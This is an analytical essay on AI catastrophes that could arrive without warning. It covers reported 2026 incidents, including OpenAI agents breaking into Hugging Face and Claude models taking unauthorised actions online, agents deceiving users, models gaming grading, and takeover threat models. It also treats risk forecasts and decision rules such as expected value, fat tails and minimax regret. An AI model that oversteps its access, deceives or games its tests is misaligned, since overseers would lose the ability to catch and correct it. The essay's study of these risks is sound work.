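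Other organisations have reported similar behaviour. Meta disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. The UK AI Security Institute saw a Claude model take unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, and 25 of those cases involved some deception. Nobody knows how many cases went unrecorded, so we can't use the list to estimate how common the behaviour is.

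Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended, and it found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task. This is a good reason not to treat the incidents as near misses for a takeover. However, the incidents do show that developers can discover misbehaviour long after it happens. If the harm were irreversible, a search like Anthropic's would come too late to prevent it.

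### A secret capability jump

A capability jump is a sudden gain in what AI models can do. Most people learn about one when a company releases a product or publishes test results. Inside the company, the first sign might be a researcher realising that a model's output is correct. Even the company's staff can miss the jump if nobody gives the model a task that reveals it.

A recent example comes from cryptography, the mathematics that keeps passwords, payments and private messages secret. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the affected algorithms in their statement, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

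The public did get a hint that July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that a model had helped the company's researchers seriously weaken HAWK, a newer digital signature scheme. The model also helped them find a better attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected systems in use. An attentive reader could have guessed that more such findings would follow, but not which systems were at risk or when.

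A jump in capability inside an American company may be less secret from the US government than from everyone else. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency responsible for protecting classified networks, that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics relevant to cryptography, according to *NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi*, a Turkish account of reporting by Axios. The same article says the NSA examines unreleased models more extensively than the public had realised. Heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that the agency asked the two companies to confine this research to small teams that coordinate closely with it.

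On 2 December, the NSA urged the agencies that run national security systems to upgrade their encryption. Other organisations can follow the same advice without knowing the details, because newer "post-quantum" standards already exist and do not share these weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic have brought forward their own switch by several years, to the first half of 2027. Withholding the methods is sensible, since publishing them now would help criminals before most organisations had upgraded, but the public has to trust the companies and the agencies when they say the threat is not immediate. The discovery itself has had some independent checking, and a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that it was new and valid.

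Everyone outside the two companies got a warning because the companies reported what they had found. The weaknesses had always existed, and the companies found them separately, which suggests that others with similar models could find them too. A hostile government that did so would have good reason to stay silent. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves make a similar point when they note that American labs are not the only research labs.

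It may already be too late for a warning to protect some secrets. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describes how intelligence agencies copy encrypted data that they cannot read, in the hope of decrypting it later. Better encryption protects future messages but not data that has already been copied. This loss of privacy and state secrets is irreversible, though it is far from a threat to civilisation.

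### Would smaller failures come first?

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". People who expect such warnings reason that abilities develop gradually, so weaker AI systems should try to escape and fail before any system can escape for good. People should eventually see these failures, which should get more alarming as the systems improve. The record for 2026 fits this expectation quite well. In March METR thought that agents could start only fragile rogue deployments, and that summer's incidents were serious but survivable.

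In *Will there be warning shots?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) answer "maybe" and advise against waiting to find out. They want to halt development of the most advanced AI. They think a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would not make a clumsy attempt that left people time to shut it down. Any disaster that people survived would therefore come from a much weaker system, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. For instance, if a terrorist used AI to start a pandemic, AI companies might argue that they should hurry to build better AI for pandemic defence.

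Yudkowsky and Soares's point about superintelligence doesn't rule out warnings from earlier systems, and they don't claim it does. The disagreement is mostly about whether people can learn enough from weak systems to control strong ones. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI with rocketry. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to a particular stretch of wire and improved the design. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers understand their systems too poorly to do the same, so they mostly retrain a misbehaving model until the bad behaviour becomes rare.

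The evidence since then is mixed. OpenAI traced its agents' behaviour to several specific patterns and found that training had rewarded some of the cheating. But Anthropic found no single root cause for the faulty reasoning in its worst incident. A fall in harmful behaviour from 80 to 30 percent also looks a lot like what Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

They also seem to be right that people can draw the wrong lesson, at least at first. OpenAI's security team treated the trouble in early July as an ordinary security problem. When Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents on 30 July, it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed they were attacking simulated targets. After a longer investigation, it withdrew that interpretation and concluded that the models had disregarded considerable evidence that the targets were real. Both companies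 corrected themselves, but this took weeks, and they had that time because the systems involved were weak.

The evidence on whether incidents change policy comes mostly from a few well-known cases. Air crashes lead to safer aircraft because investigators can usually establish the cause and regulators can require a fix. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and some scientists suspected a laboratory accident, but scientists never agreed on where the virus came from. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that risky research on viruses continued "largely unfettered" as of August 2025. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Shocks seem to change policy most when people agree on the cause or when somebody has a plan ready, even one that doesn't fit the cause.

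An AI-assisted pandemic would be a poor warning shot by this standard, because investigators might never learn whether the attackers had used AI. The Hugging Face incident was a better one, because OpenAI identified its own models as the cause. Two days later, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to throttle their systems, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI. OpenAI delayed Astra, but announced on 1 September, six days after publishing its technical report on the incident, that a broad release would follow soon.

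This reaction was more than the "collective shrug" that Yudkowsky and Soares say greeted earlier warning signs. But OpenAI could already have stopped its tests on 27 June, so a kill switch alone would probably have changed little. More capable systems may also be harder to catch, so people eventually seeing these failures is only weak evidence that they will see later ones.

### How strong is the evidence?

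The table has separate grades for the evidence that people could miss the signal and the evidence that the loss could be irreversible, because one is often much stronger than the other.

| Candidate | Could people miss the signal? | Could the loss be irreversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Moderate evidence: a small group can hide its work, but there is no known AI-assisted attack to learn from | Strong evidence: nobody can recall a contagious virus |
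| Cyberattack on shared infrastructure | Strong evidence: two of Anthropic's three victims noticed nothing | Weak evidence: victims have usually recovered, though stolen secrets stay stolen |
| Loss of control | Strong evidence: misbehaviour went unnoticed or misunderstood for weeks at OpenAI and months at Anthropic | Weak evidence: the argument is theoretical so far |
| Secret capability jump | Strong evidence for the public, weaker for the US government | Depends on what people do with the capability |

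Biological misuse has the strongest overall case, as the only candidate with at least moderate evidence in both columns. The main uncertainty is how much AI adds to an existing danger. The laboratory trial suggests that the models of mid-2025 added little for novices, and a repeat with current models could change that assessment in either direction.

For loss of control, the evidence about missed signals has become much stronger during 2026, but the evidence about irreversible harm has hardly changed. Cyberattack is the risk most likely to cause trouble soon, but the weakest candidate for a catastrophe in its own right. A capability jump does no damage by itself, but it can make the other three risks harder to see coming because defenders would be preparing for the models they know about.

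## How large is the group of risks that give no warning?

Estimating the chance that AI causes a catastrophe without warning requires two numbers. The first is the chance of an AI catastrophe over some period. The second is the *unwarned share*, the fraction of such catastrophes that would give no usable warning.

**chance of an unwarned catastrophe = chance of catastrophe × unwarned share**

Suppose an adviser tells a minister that the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent, and that 20 percent of that chance comes from risks that give no warning. The chance of a catastrophe without warning is then 1 percent. A less worried colleague puts the two figures at 0.5 percent and 5 percent, which gives 0.025 percent, or 1 in 4,000, so their answers differ by a factor of forty. Even if they agreed that the chance of catastrophe was 5 percent, their answers would still differ by a factor of four. The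 minister usually could not learn why from published forecasts, because most give only the overall chance of catastrophe.

### The chance of catastrophe

The most useful current figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of surveys that began with more than 300 AI experts, about 60 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and 1,400 members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the May and June 2026 round. The institute asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population (over 800 million people today) within five years.

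The table gives the median answers. The top two rows, which make no assumption about how fast AI improves, come from Insider.gr's reprint of a Bloomberg article.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, assuming slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, assuming rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

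In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt.

Less time to adapt probably also means fewer usable warnings, so the chance of catastrophe and the unwarned share are likely to rise together. If they do, averaging each separately and then multiplying understates the chance of an unwarned catastrophe. For example, the experts' figures for 2100 put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent with rapid progress and 2 percent with slow progress. If the two scenarios are equally likely, and the unwarned share is 40 percent in the rapid one and 5 percent in the slow one, the chance of an unwarned catastrophe is 4 percent with rapid progress and 0.1 percent with slow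 progress, or 2.05 percent on average. Multiplying the average chance of catastrophe (6 percent) by the average unwarned share (22.5 percent) gives only 1.35 percent.

Another large survey produced much higher estimates. In late 2025, MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts answered anonymously in three rounds and saw one another's reasoning between rounds, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. They thought that if current trends continue, 18 of the 24 risks each have more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Qazinform's *What catastrophes could AI cause by 2030?* gives the chance as 21.5 percent for dangerous AI capabilities, 21 percent for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, and 18 percent for the concentration of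 power.

Those figures are about seventy times the LEAP experts' 0.3 percent for the same year, but much of the gap probably comes from how catastrophe is defined. In the MIT study, it could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm. A cyberattack that cost businesses $100 billion would count, even though most of the victims would recover. The 24 categories also overlap, and the researchers warn against combining them into one overall probability, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). The study is good evidence that specialists expect serious trouble soon, but we can learn little from it about irreversible harm.

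Answers also depend on who is asked. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* describes a survey in which 40 percent of respondents saw at least a 5 percent chance of AI causing a catastrophe that killed 10 million people. A third expected humans to lose control of AI within ten years, with no way to regain it. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economics writer Tim Harford (2026) cites this alongside the view of the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10 percent "not unreasonable" but added that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate.

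A median can also hide a wide spread. In a December 2024 survey of researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10 percent, according to the commentator Richard Hanania in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* A quarter of the researchers put the chance at 1 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 25 percent or more. Few policy conclusions would suit both ends of that range. Forecasters also disagreed in a 2022 tournament, where AI specialists put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3 percent and superforecasters put it at 0.38 percent.

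Forecasters have a mixed record on AI and have tended to underestimate its progress. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert predicted that the best model would score 14 percent on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The set had only 15 problems, but the institute had found similar underestimates on three other tests. If the experts are also underestimating how fast AI will improve from here, their 2 percent estimate for 2050 is probably too low. But by their own estimates, it would rise only to about 5 percent even if rapid progress were certain.

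### The unwarned share

None of these surveys estimates the share of risks that give no warning. The closest evidence is a LEAP question about smaller harms. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70 percent and the public 35 percent. If such an event usually comes before a catastrophe, people will usually have at least a chance to respond.

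But 62 percent leaves a 38 percent chance that no such event happens by then. If smaller events and catastrophes were unrelated, a catastrophe at the end of 2050 would have a 38 percent chance of being the first major harm from AI, and the chance would be higher for an earlier catastrophe. They are probably related, since the same powerful and poorly controlled systems could cause both, which makes it more likely that a smaller event would come first. Even then, the smaller event might not be a useful warning. The forecasters most often expected errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, and people would learn little about an engineered virus from a power cut caused by faulty software. The 38 percent figure is therefore a reason not to assume that a smaller disaster will come first, though it isn't an estimate of the share of risks that give no warning.

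The panel disagreed about this. Some forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules before any catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

AI systems that make forecasts may eventually help. Harford describes one project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which such systems put the chance of AI killing about a billion people below 0.5 percent by 2030 and below 5 percent by 2050. They also forecast smaller losses, which people can observe and might use to learn about larger ones. That should work best for harms that come in many sizes, as floods do, but a catastrophe without warning may have no smaller versions to count.

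The share of risks that give no warning is also harder to estimate because doing so means answering a conditional question, about what would be true if a catastrophe happened. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. They did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before the post, and the specialists Alexander spoke to thought they were still behind the top superforecasters on these.

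For now, anyone estimating the chance of a catastrophe without warning has to assume what share of catastrophes would come that way. This table combines LEAP medians for 2050 with three assumed shares.

| Chance of catastrophe by 2050 | Share of 5% | Share of 20% | Share of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88% (superforecasters) | 0.04% | 0.18% | 0.44% |
| 2% (experts) | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1% |
| 5% (experts, rapid progress) | 0.25% | 1% | 2.5% |

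The highest figure is nearly sixty times the lowest, because the assumed shares differ by a factor of ten and the forecasts by a factor of less than six. The true range is wider, because each forecast here is a median and individual forecasters differ much more than the medians do.

### Sudden collapse and slow erosion

The survey questions are mostly about events, but a catastrophe could also build up gradually. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. A *decisive* catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An *accumulative* one begins with smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society, until a triggering event, which may itself be modest, causes a collapse from which society can't recover.

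AI-generated lies could destroy a country's trust in its officials, AI-assisted fraud could weaken its banks, and its hospitals and power companies could all come to depend on the same few AI systems. None of this would be fatal, but a cyberattack that the country would once have survived easily could then knock out one of those systems, and the failures would spread from one service to the next while nobody believed the government's instructions.

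Whether a catastrophe is decisive or accumulative does not determine whether people will see it coming. A takeover might follow years of visible incidents with weaker systems, and slow erosion gives plenty of signals without showing how close the collapse is. Officials in the imaginary country might know that fraud was rising every year and still have no idea that one more attack would cause a collapse. Kasirzadeh suggests ways to look for the critical threshold, including historical trends, expert judgement and regular monitoring, but does not try to set one.

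Still, those officials could have fought fraud for its own sake, without knowing that it might contribute to a collapse. This kind of catastrophe offers many more chances for adaptive response than a secret virus would, so most accumulative catastrophes probably fall outside the unwarned tail. Counting them raises the estimated chance of catastrophe but lowers the unwarned share, so a high estimate of total AI risk doesn't necessarily imply a large unwarned tail.

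The LEAP question would count the final collapse if enough people died within five years, but not a decline in which people permanently lost control of their institutions without mass deaths.

### Can anyone put a probability on this?

Narayanan and Kapoor think the figures for the most extreme outcomes are too poor to guide policy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that by far the most speculative risk they discuss is catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers never intended. They call a risk *speculative* if its true probability may be zero and further observation or research could settle whether it is.

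Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already either on course to hit or not, and the 2 percent reflected only how well astronomers had measured its path. More measurements settled the question. They contrast this with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes mostly from decisions nobody has made yet, so further observation is unlikely to remove it.

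Scientists working on what became the Manhattan Project worried about a speculative risk, that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In 1942, Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others settled the question by calculating that the air would lose energy faster than the reactions could release it, as Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recounts. The first bomb test went ahead three years later.

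Nobody can yet do a calculation like Bethe's for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor make this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay they republished in 2026. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of a *reference class*, a group of similar drivers, and an astronomer can use the laws of motion. Extinction caused by AI has neither a good reference class nor a reliable model. People have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as reference classes, but we can't infer from either whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the LEAP project.

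Numbers based on judgement can also look firmer than they are once other people use them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, built a worked example in which developing AI at full speed leads to catastrophe 75 percent of the time. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses this figure in a model of how an AI company should divide its computing power. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research, much of it early on, cuts the risk from 75 to 51 percent. When Gan starts from 25 percent instead, the risk falls to 14 percent. Gan says these are results of a scenario built from risk judgements, not estimated probabilities.

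The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea of a separate category of speculative risk, arguing that estimates of nuclear war have much the same defect as estimates of AI risk. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16 to 40 percent. Elsewhere, two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Nobody would stick to the rate from the obvious reference class, one nuclear conflict in eighty years, after hearing Vladimir Putin announce on television that he was starting a nuclear war. The AI Futures Project concedes that AI is harder to forecast, but sees this as a difference of degree.

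Its other argument is a comparison with COVID-19. On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the virus. "Growthers" looked at how fast cases were multiplying and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" thought very bad outcomes were unlikely because most of the world changes slowly most of the time. The AI Futures Project compares the base-raters to people who set AI risk aside as speculative. It accepts that some scares come to nothing, as the panic over Halley's Comet did in 1910, but argues that being very unsure about a danger is no reason to act as if it didn't exist.

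The nuclear comparison shows that a risk without a solid probability can still deserve attention. It doesn't make the AI estimates any better, since the same method produced estimates of nuclear war that differ tenfold. Narayanan and Kapoor do not advise treating the risk as zero. They want governments to fund research that reduces the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project admits that it is inferring that Narayanan and Kapoor advise giving such risks less attention.

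The COVID-19 example is weaker evidence about risks that give no warning than it first appears, because by March 2020 anyone could follow the case counts. Many people discounted that warning, which shows the danger of waiting for certainty before acting on a signal, but this lesson doesn't apply to a catastrophe that gives no signal.

Astronomers also knew they had until 2032 to find out whether the asteroid would hit, and they got their answer years before then. Research on AI is useful in the same way only if it produces answers before somebody builds the dangerous system, and nobody knows when that would be.

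### The disagreements behind the numbers

High and low estimates differ in large part because people disagree about how quickly AI will speed up AI research, whether AI systems can gain dangerous power without slow adoption across society, and whether serious failures will appear first in weak systems.

Recent evidence bears most directly on the speed of research. METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from these figures that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which puts the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They now all expect AI that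 can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, even the most bullish of them gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

This evidence favours the AI Futures Project over Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject a fast takeoff. But it comes from one company and has a wide margin of error, and a doubling of speed now doesn't show that speed will keep rising. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander, who has worked with the AI Futures Project, calls the pace of self-improvement one of the biggest gaps in his thinking. Nobody knows whether progress would speed up sharply or fizzle out once AI supplies far more research talent than the available computers can run experiments for.

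Even if research did speed up, Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the danger to come from deploying AI, which is slow because people and organisations have to change how they work. By August 2024, 40 percent of US adults had used generative AI, but they used it for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. The AI Futures Project answers that the boldest users matter more than the average ones, and that its scenario needs only AI companies, governments and armed forces to adopt AI quickly. It cites a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. Alexander is less sure that adoption will be quick, and gives even odds that at least ten years will pass between AI being able to do 90 percent of office work and actually doing half of it.

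The incidents of 2026 weaken the claim that AI systems become dangerous only after deployment. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before any customer had the model. *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Harvard Gazette, 2026) reports that agents from four companies breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in the United States and Australia that year. But breaking into servers falls far short of gaining control over a country's power stations or army, and slow adoption may still make that kind of control hard to gain.

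The same incidents are evidence that failures do appear first in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe. In a November 2026 Breakthrough Journal essay, two writers compare the incidents to test flights, which push an aircraft to its limits so that engineers can find out what breaks. The writers, who usually cover environmental policy and claim no special knowledge of AI, point out that every well-known case involved models in tests designed to stretch them. They blame the Hugging Face break-in on the agents' training and on the test, which set impossible tasks in a poorly secured environment. They find no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards.

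This reading of the causes is fair but only partly reassuring. A test flight is useful because the aircraft that passengers board will behave much like the one the engineers tested, but a much more capable AI system might not behave like the systems tested before it. In the same month, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, as Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. If he is right, the most capable models could also be the best at passing the tests meant to reveal the danger, and the share of risks that give no warning would grow as AI improved.

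The Breakthrough Journal essay also calls the idea of misalignment incoherent, because people apply the word both to a model that obeys a request for a bioweapon and to one that disobeys instructions by hacking a website. The word is too broad, but we can ask without the word whether people could lose control of an AI system, so the objection is not by itself a reason to think that loss of control is less likely.

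The authors prefer to focus on catastrophes short of extinction, especially those that people cause with AI. This emphasis may lower the estimated chance of an AI takeover, but biological misuse remains a risk. The share of that risk that would come without warning depends mainly on how well attackers can hide, so someone who dismisses misalignment altogether could still think the share is high.

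## How much weight should a danger of unknown size get?

Suppose a minister can afford one of two measures between now and 2050. The resilience measure pays for faster software patching and better fraud detection, and it reduces everyday AI-related harm from 10 units to 8. The prevention measure is a licensing scheme for AI models that could help someone design a virus. It halves the chance of a catastrophe that comes without warning and does 1,000 units of harm, but it doesn't reduce everyday harm. The estimates of that chance above range from 0.04 to 2.5 percent.

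Economists, statisticians and philosophers have proposed several rules for choices like this, and the rules often disagree.

### Expected value

The usual method is to multiply each possible loss by its probability, add up the results and choose the option with the lowest total. If *p* is the chance of the catastrophe, the expected loss is 8 + 1,000*p* with the resilience measure and 10 + 500*p* with prevention. Prevention is better when *p* is above 0.4 percent.

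| Chance of catastrophe | Units saved by resilience | Units saved by prevention |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 2 | 0.2 |
| 0.4% | 2 | 2 |
| 2.5% | 2 | 12.5 |

Estimates of *p* fall well above and well below the break-even point, so two ministers who agree about everything else could reasonably make opposite choices. The other inputs matter just as much. If the catastrophe would cost 10,000 units, prevention is the better choice whenever *p* is above 0.04 percent. If licences would lower the chance of catastrophe by only a hundredth instead of a half, *p* would have to exceed 20 percent. People argue mostly about *p*, but the effectiveness of a licensing scheme is probably easier to study.

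### When the expected loss has no limit

The example assumes that the catastrophe has a known size. In reality the loss could take a range of values, and the worst of them may account for most of the expected loss. If a loss ten times as large is always a hundred times less likely, each tenfold step up in size adds a tenth as much to the expected loss as the step before, and the total is finite. But if it is only ten times less likely, each step adds the same amount, and the total grows without limit.

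In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Weitzman (2009) argued that some real dangers behave in this second way. His "dismal theorem" is about how much people today should give up to have one more unit of consumption in the future. In the standard model, if future consumption is a fraction *C* of today's, an extra unit is worth *C*^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much to people living on a tenth of today's consumption.

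To find the average value of that extra unit, an economist needs the probability of each level of *C*. If the logarithm of *C* follows a bell curve of known width, the average is finite. But the economist has to estimate the width from a limited record, which contains few extreme events or none. Allowing for the possibility that the curve is wider than it looks gives the distribution a *fat tail*, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. The value of an extra unit rises exponentially as outcomes get worse, so the average is infinite, and it stays infinite with any finite amount of data.

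The theorem holds only if people cannot rule out a very wide curve from what they already know, the danger could destroy nearly all consumption, and the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.

Weitzman avoided the conclusion that society should spend everything it has on climate change by setting a floor under consumption, based on how much people would pay to lower the risk of civilisation ending. The answer then depends heavily on how much society values its survival. If it values survival at 1,000 times its current consumption and faces a 0.5 percent chance of a life-ending catastrophe, it should be willing to give up about 83 percent of consumption to remove the risk. With 100 in place of 1,000, his formula gives 33 percent, and nobody knows which multiple is closer to the truth.

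He listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen or so comparable dangers, though he found climate change more worrying than any of them. He compared the dangers by asking how much people know that limits the worst case. Astronomers know a lot about orbits and past collisions, so they can put the chance of a giant asteroid strike very low. By that standard AI looks more like climate change, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes and no accepted theory that limits how bad one could be.

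### The replies to Weitzman

In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) objects to the assumption that an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. Zero consumption usually means death, and people put a very high but finite value on avoiding death. If the value of an extra unit is capped, the expected benefit of prevention is finite, however fat the tail.

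He also shows that a thin tail can justify more spending than a fat one. He compares two distributions for global warming that each give about a 10 percent chance of at least 4.5°C. The fat-tailed one gives a higher chance of 10°C or more (4.1 percent against 0.67 percent), but the thin-tailed one gives a higher chance of 2°C or more (36 percent against 23 percent). In his simplest case, the thin-tailed distribution makes prevention worth more if the value of an extra unit stops rising at any temperature below nearly 10°C. So knowing that AI risk has a fat tail wouldn't settle how much to spend on it.

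Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, points out that the expected loss is infinite only if the tail is very fat or people are very averse to risk. In a simplified version of the theorem, the expected loss is finite as long as risk aversion, η, is less than one plus the exponent that describes how quickly the tail shrinks. He estimated this exponent from falls in national output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For all the disasters together it was 4.22, so η would have to be above 5.22 for the expected loss to be infinite, which is higher than economists normally find.

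The evidence from the worst disasters is less reassuring. For falls of more than 70 percent, Nordhaus's exponent is 2.36, with a large margin of error, so an η of about 3.4 would be enough, which is within the usual range of 1.5 to 4 that Pindyck gives. The sample also consists of countries that survived and had neighbours to trade with or borrow from, so we can't learn much from it about a catastrophe that hits every country and allows no recovery.

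Nordhaus also makes a point that is more useful to the minister. The theorem contains no policies, and a terrible tail matters to a decision only if some available policy would change it. If nobody could deflect the largest asteroids, they would be equally likely to hit under every plan, so a planner could ignore them. The minister should therefore ask which of the worst outcomes a licence would prevent. If the most capable attackers would ignore the licensing scheme, the danger of their attacks is no reason to adopt it.

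Weitzman (2011) told his critics that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind the theorem than to its technicalities, and that seems the right way to treat it. Pindyck and Nordhaus show that the infinite answer comes from particular assumptions, but a finite answer that changes from 33 to 83 percent depending on one unknown input is still a poor guide for a minister.

### Why catastrophes can't be judged one at a time

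A minister who takes AI seriously also has to think about pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that it can be wrong for a government to prevent them all, even if preventing each one looks worth the cost on its own.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at some future date, and each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35 percent of consumption, now and at that date. With η equal to 2, people would give up 40 percent to prevent one of them, so each project passes a cost-benefit test. The resulting welfare levels are negative, so a number closer to zero is better.

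| Decision | Welfare |
|---|---|
| Prevent neither | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | −4.73 |

The best choice is to prevent exactly one. After people have given up 35 percent of their consumption for the first project, another sacrifice hurts more, so the second project is worth only 33 percent of what they have left, but it still costs 35 percent.

Other dangers also have an opposite effect, because a society that expects to be poorer values protection against further losses more. People would give up 33 percent to prevent one catastrophe if it were the only threat, but 40 percent if they also faced the other.

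Dealing with the biggest problem first can be a mistake too. In an example from Martin and Pindyck, preventing the first of three catastrophes has by far the largest benefit relative to its cost, but the best plan is to prevent the other two and accept the first.

These results apply to projects that take up a noticeable share of the economy, or to many smaller ones. Halting the development of advanced AI might be that expensive, so a government would have to weigh it together with its plans for other catastrophes. The minister's licensing scheme probably wouldn't be that expensive, so the ordinary cost-benefit test is good enough for it. Martin and Pindyck also allow for projects that reduce more than one danger. Better pandemic defences are one candidate, since they help whether a virus comes from a bat, a laboratory accident or someone using AI.

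### Minimax regret

Some decision rules are meant to work without the probability. One is *minimax regret*, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. An option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the option that would have been best in hindsight, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

If the minister chooses resilience and the chance of catastrophe is really 2.5 percent, resilience saves 2 units when prevention would have saved 12.5, so the regret is 10.5. If the minister chooses prevention and the chance is really 0.04 percent, the regret is 1.8. A minister using minimax regret would therefore choose prevention.

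The minister has in effect estimated the probability, because with two options and losses like these, minimax regret always gives the same answer as an expected-value calculation that uses the middle of the range, here 1.27 percent. The result depends heavily on the top of the range. If the highest credible estimate were 0.7 percent, the minister would choose resilience. Anyone who can add a more extreme scenario to the list can change the decision, even if they think the scenario very unlikely.

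Adding an option that nobody chooses can also change the decision. Suppose the minister could instead spend the money on speeding up the use of AI, which would gain 14 units if the danger is low and nothing if it is high. The largest regrets are now 12 for resilience, 13.8 for prevention and 12.5 for faster adoption. The minister switches from prevention to resilience, although neither measure has changed. A rule that allows this is hard to defend, but calculating the regrets still helps show which mistake would be worse.

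### Precaution against ruin

*The Precautionary Principle* (2014), by Nassim Taleb and four co-authors, argues that cost-benefit analysis is the wrong tool for a harm that could spread everywhere and end everything, which it calls *ruin*. For a gambler who takes small, favourable bets, the average result is a good guide. But if each bet also carries a small chance of ending the game for good, a gambler who keeps playing will almost certainly be ruined, however good each bet looks on its own. Where ruin is plausible, the paper argues that the people who propose an activity should have to show that it is safe.

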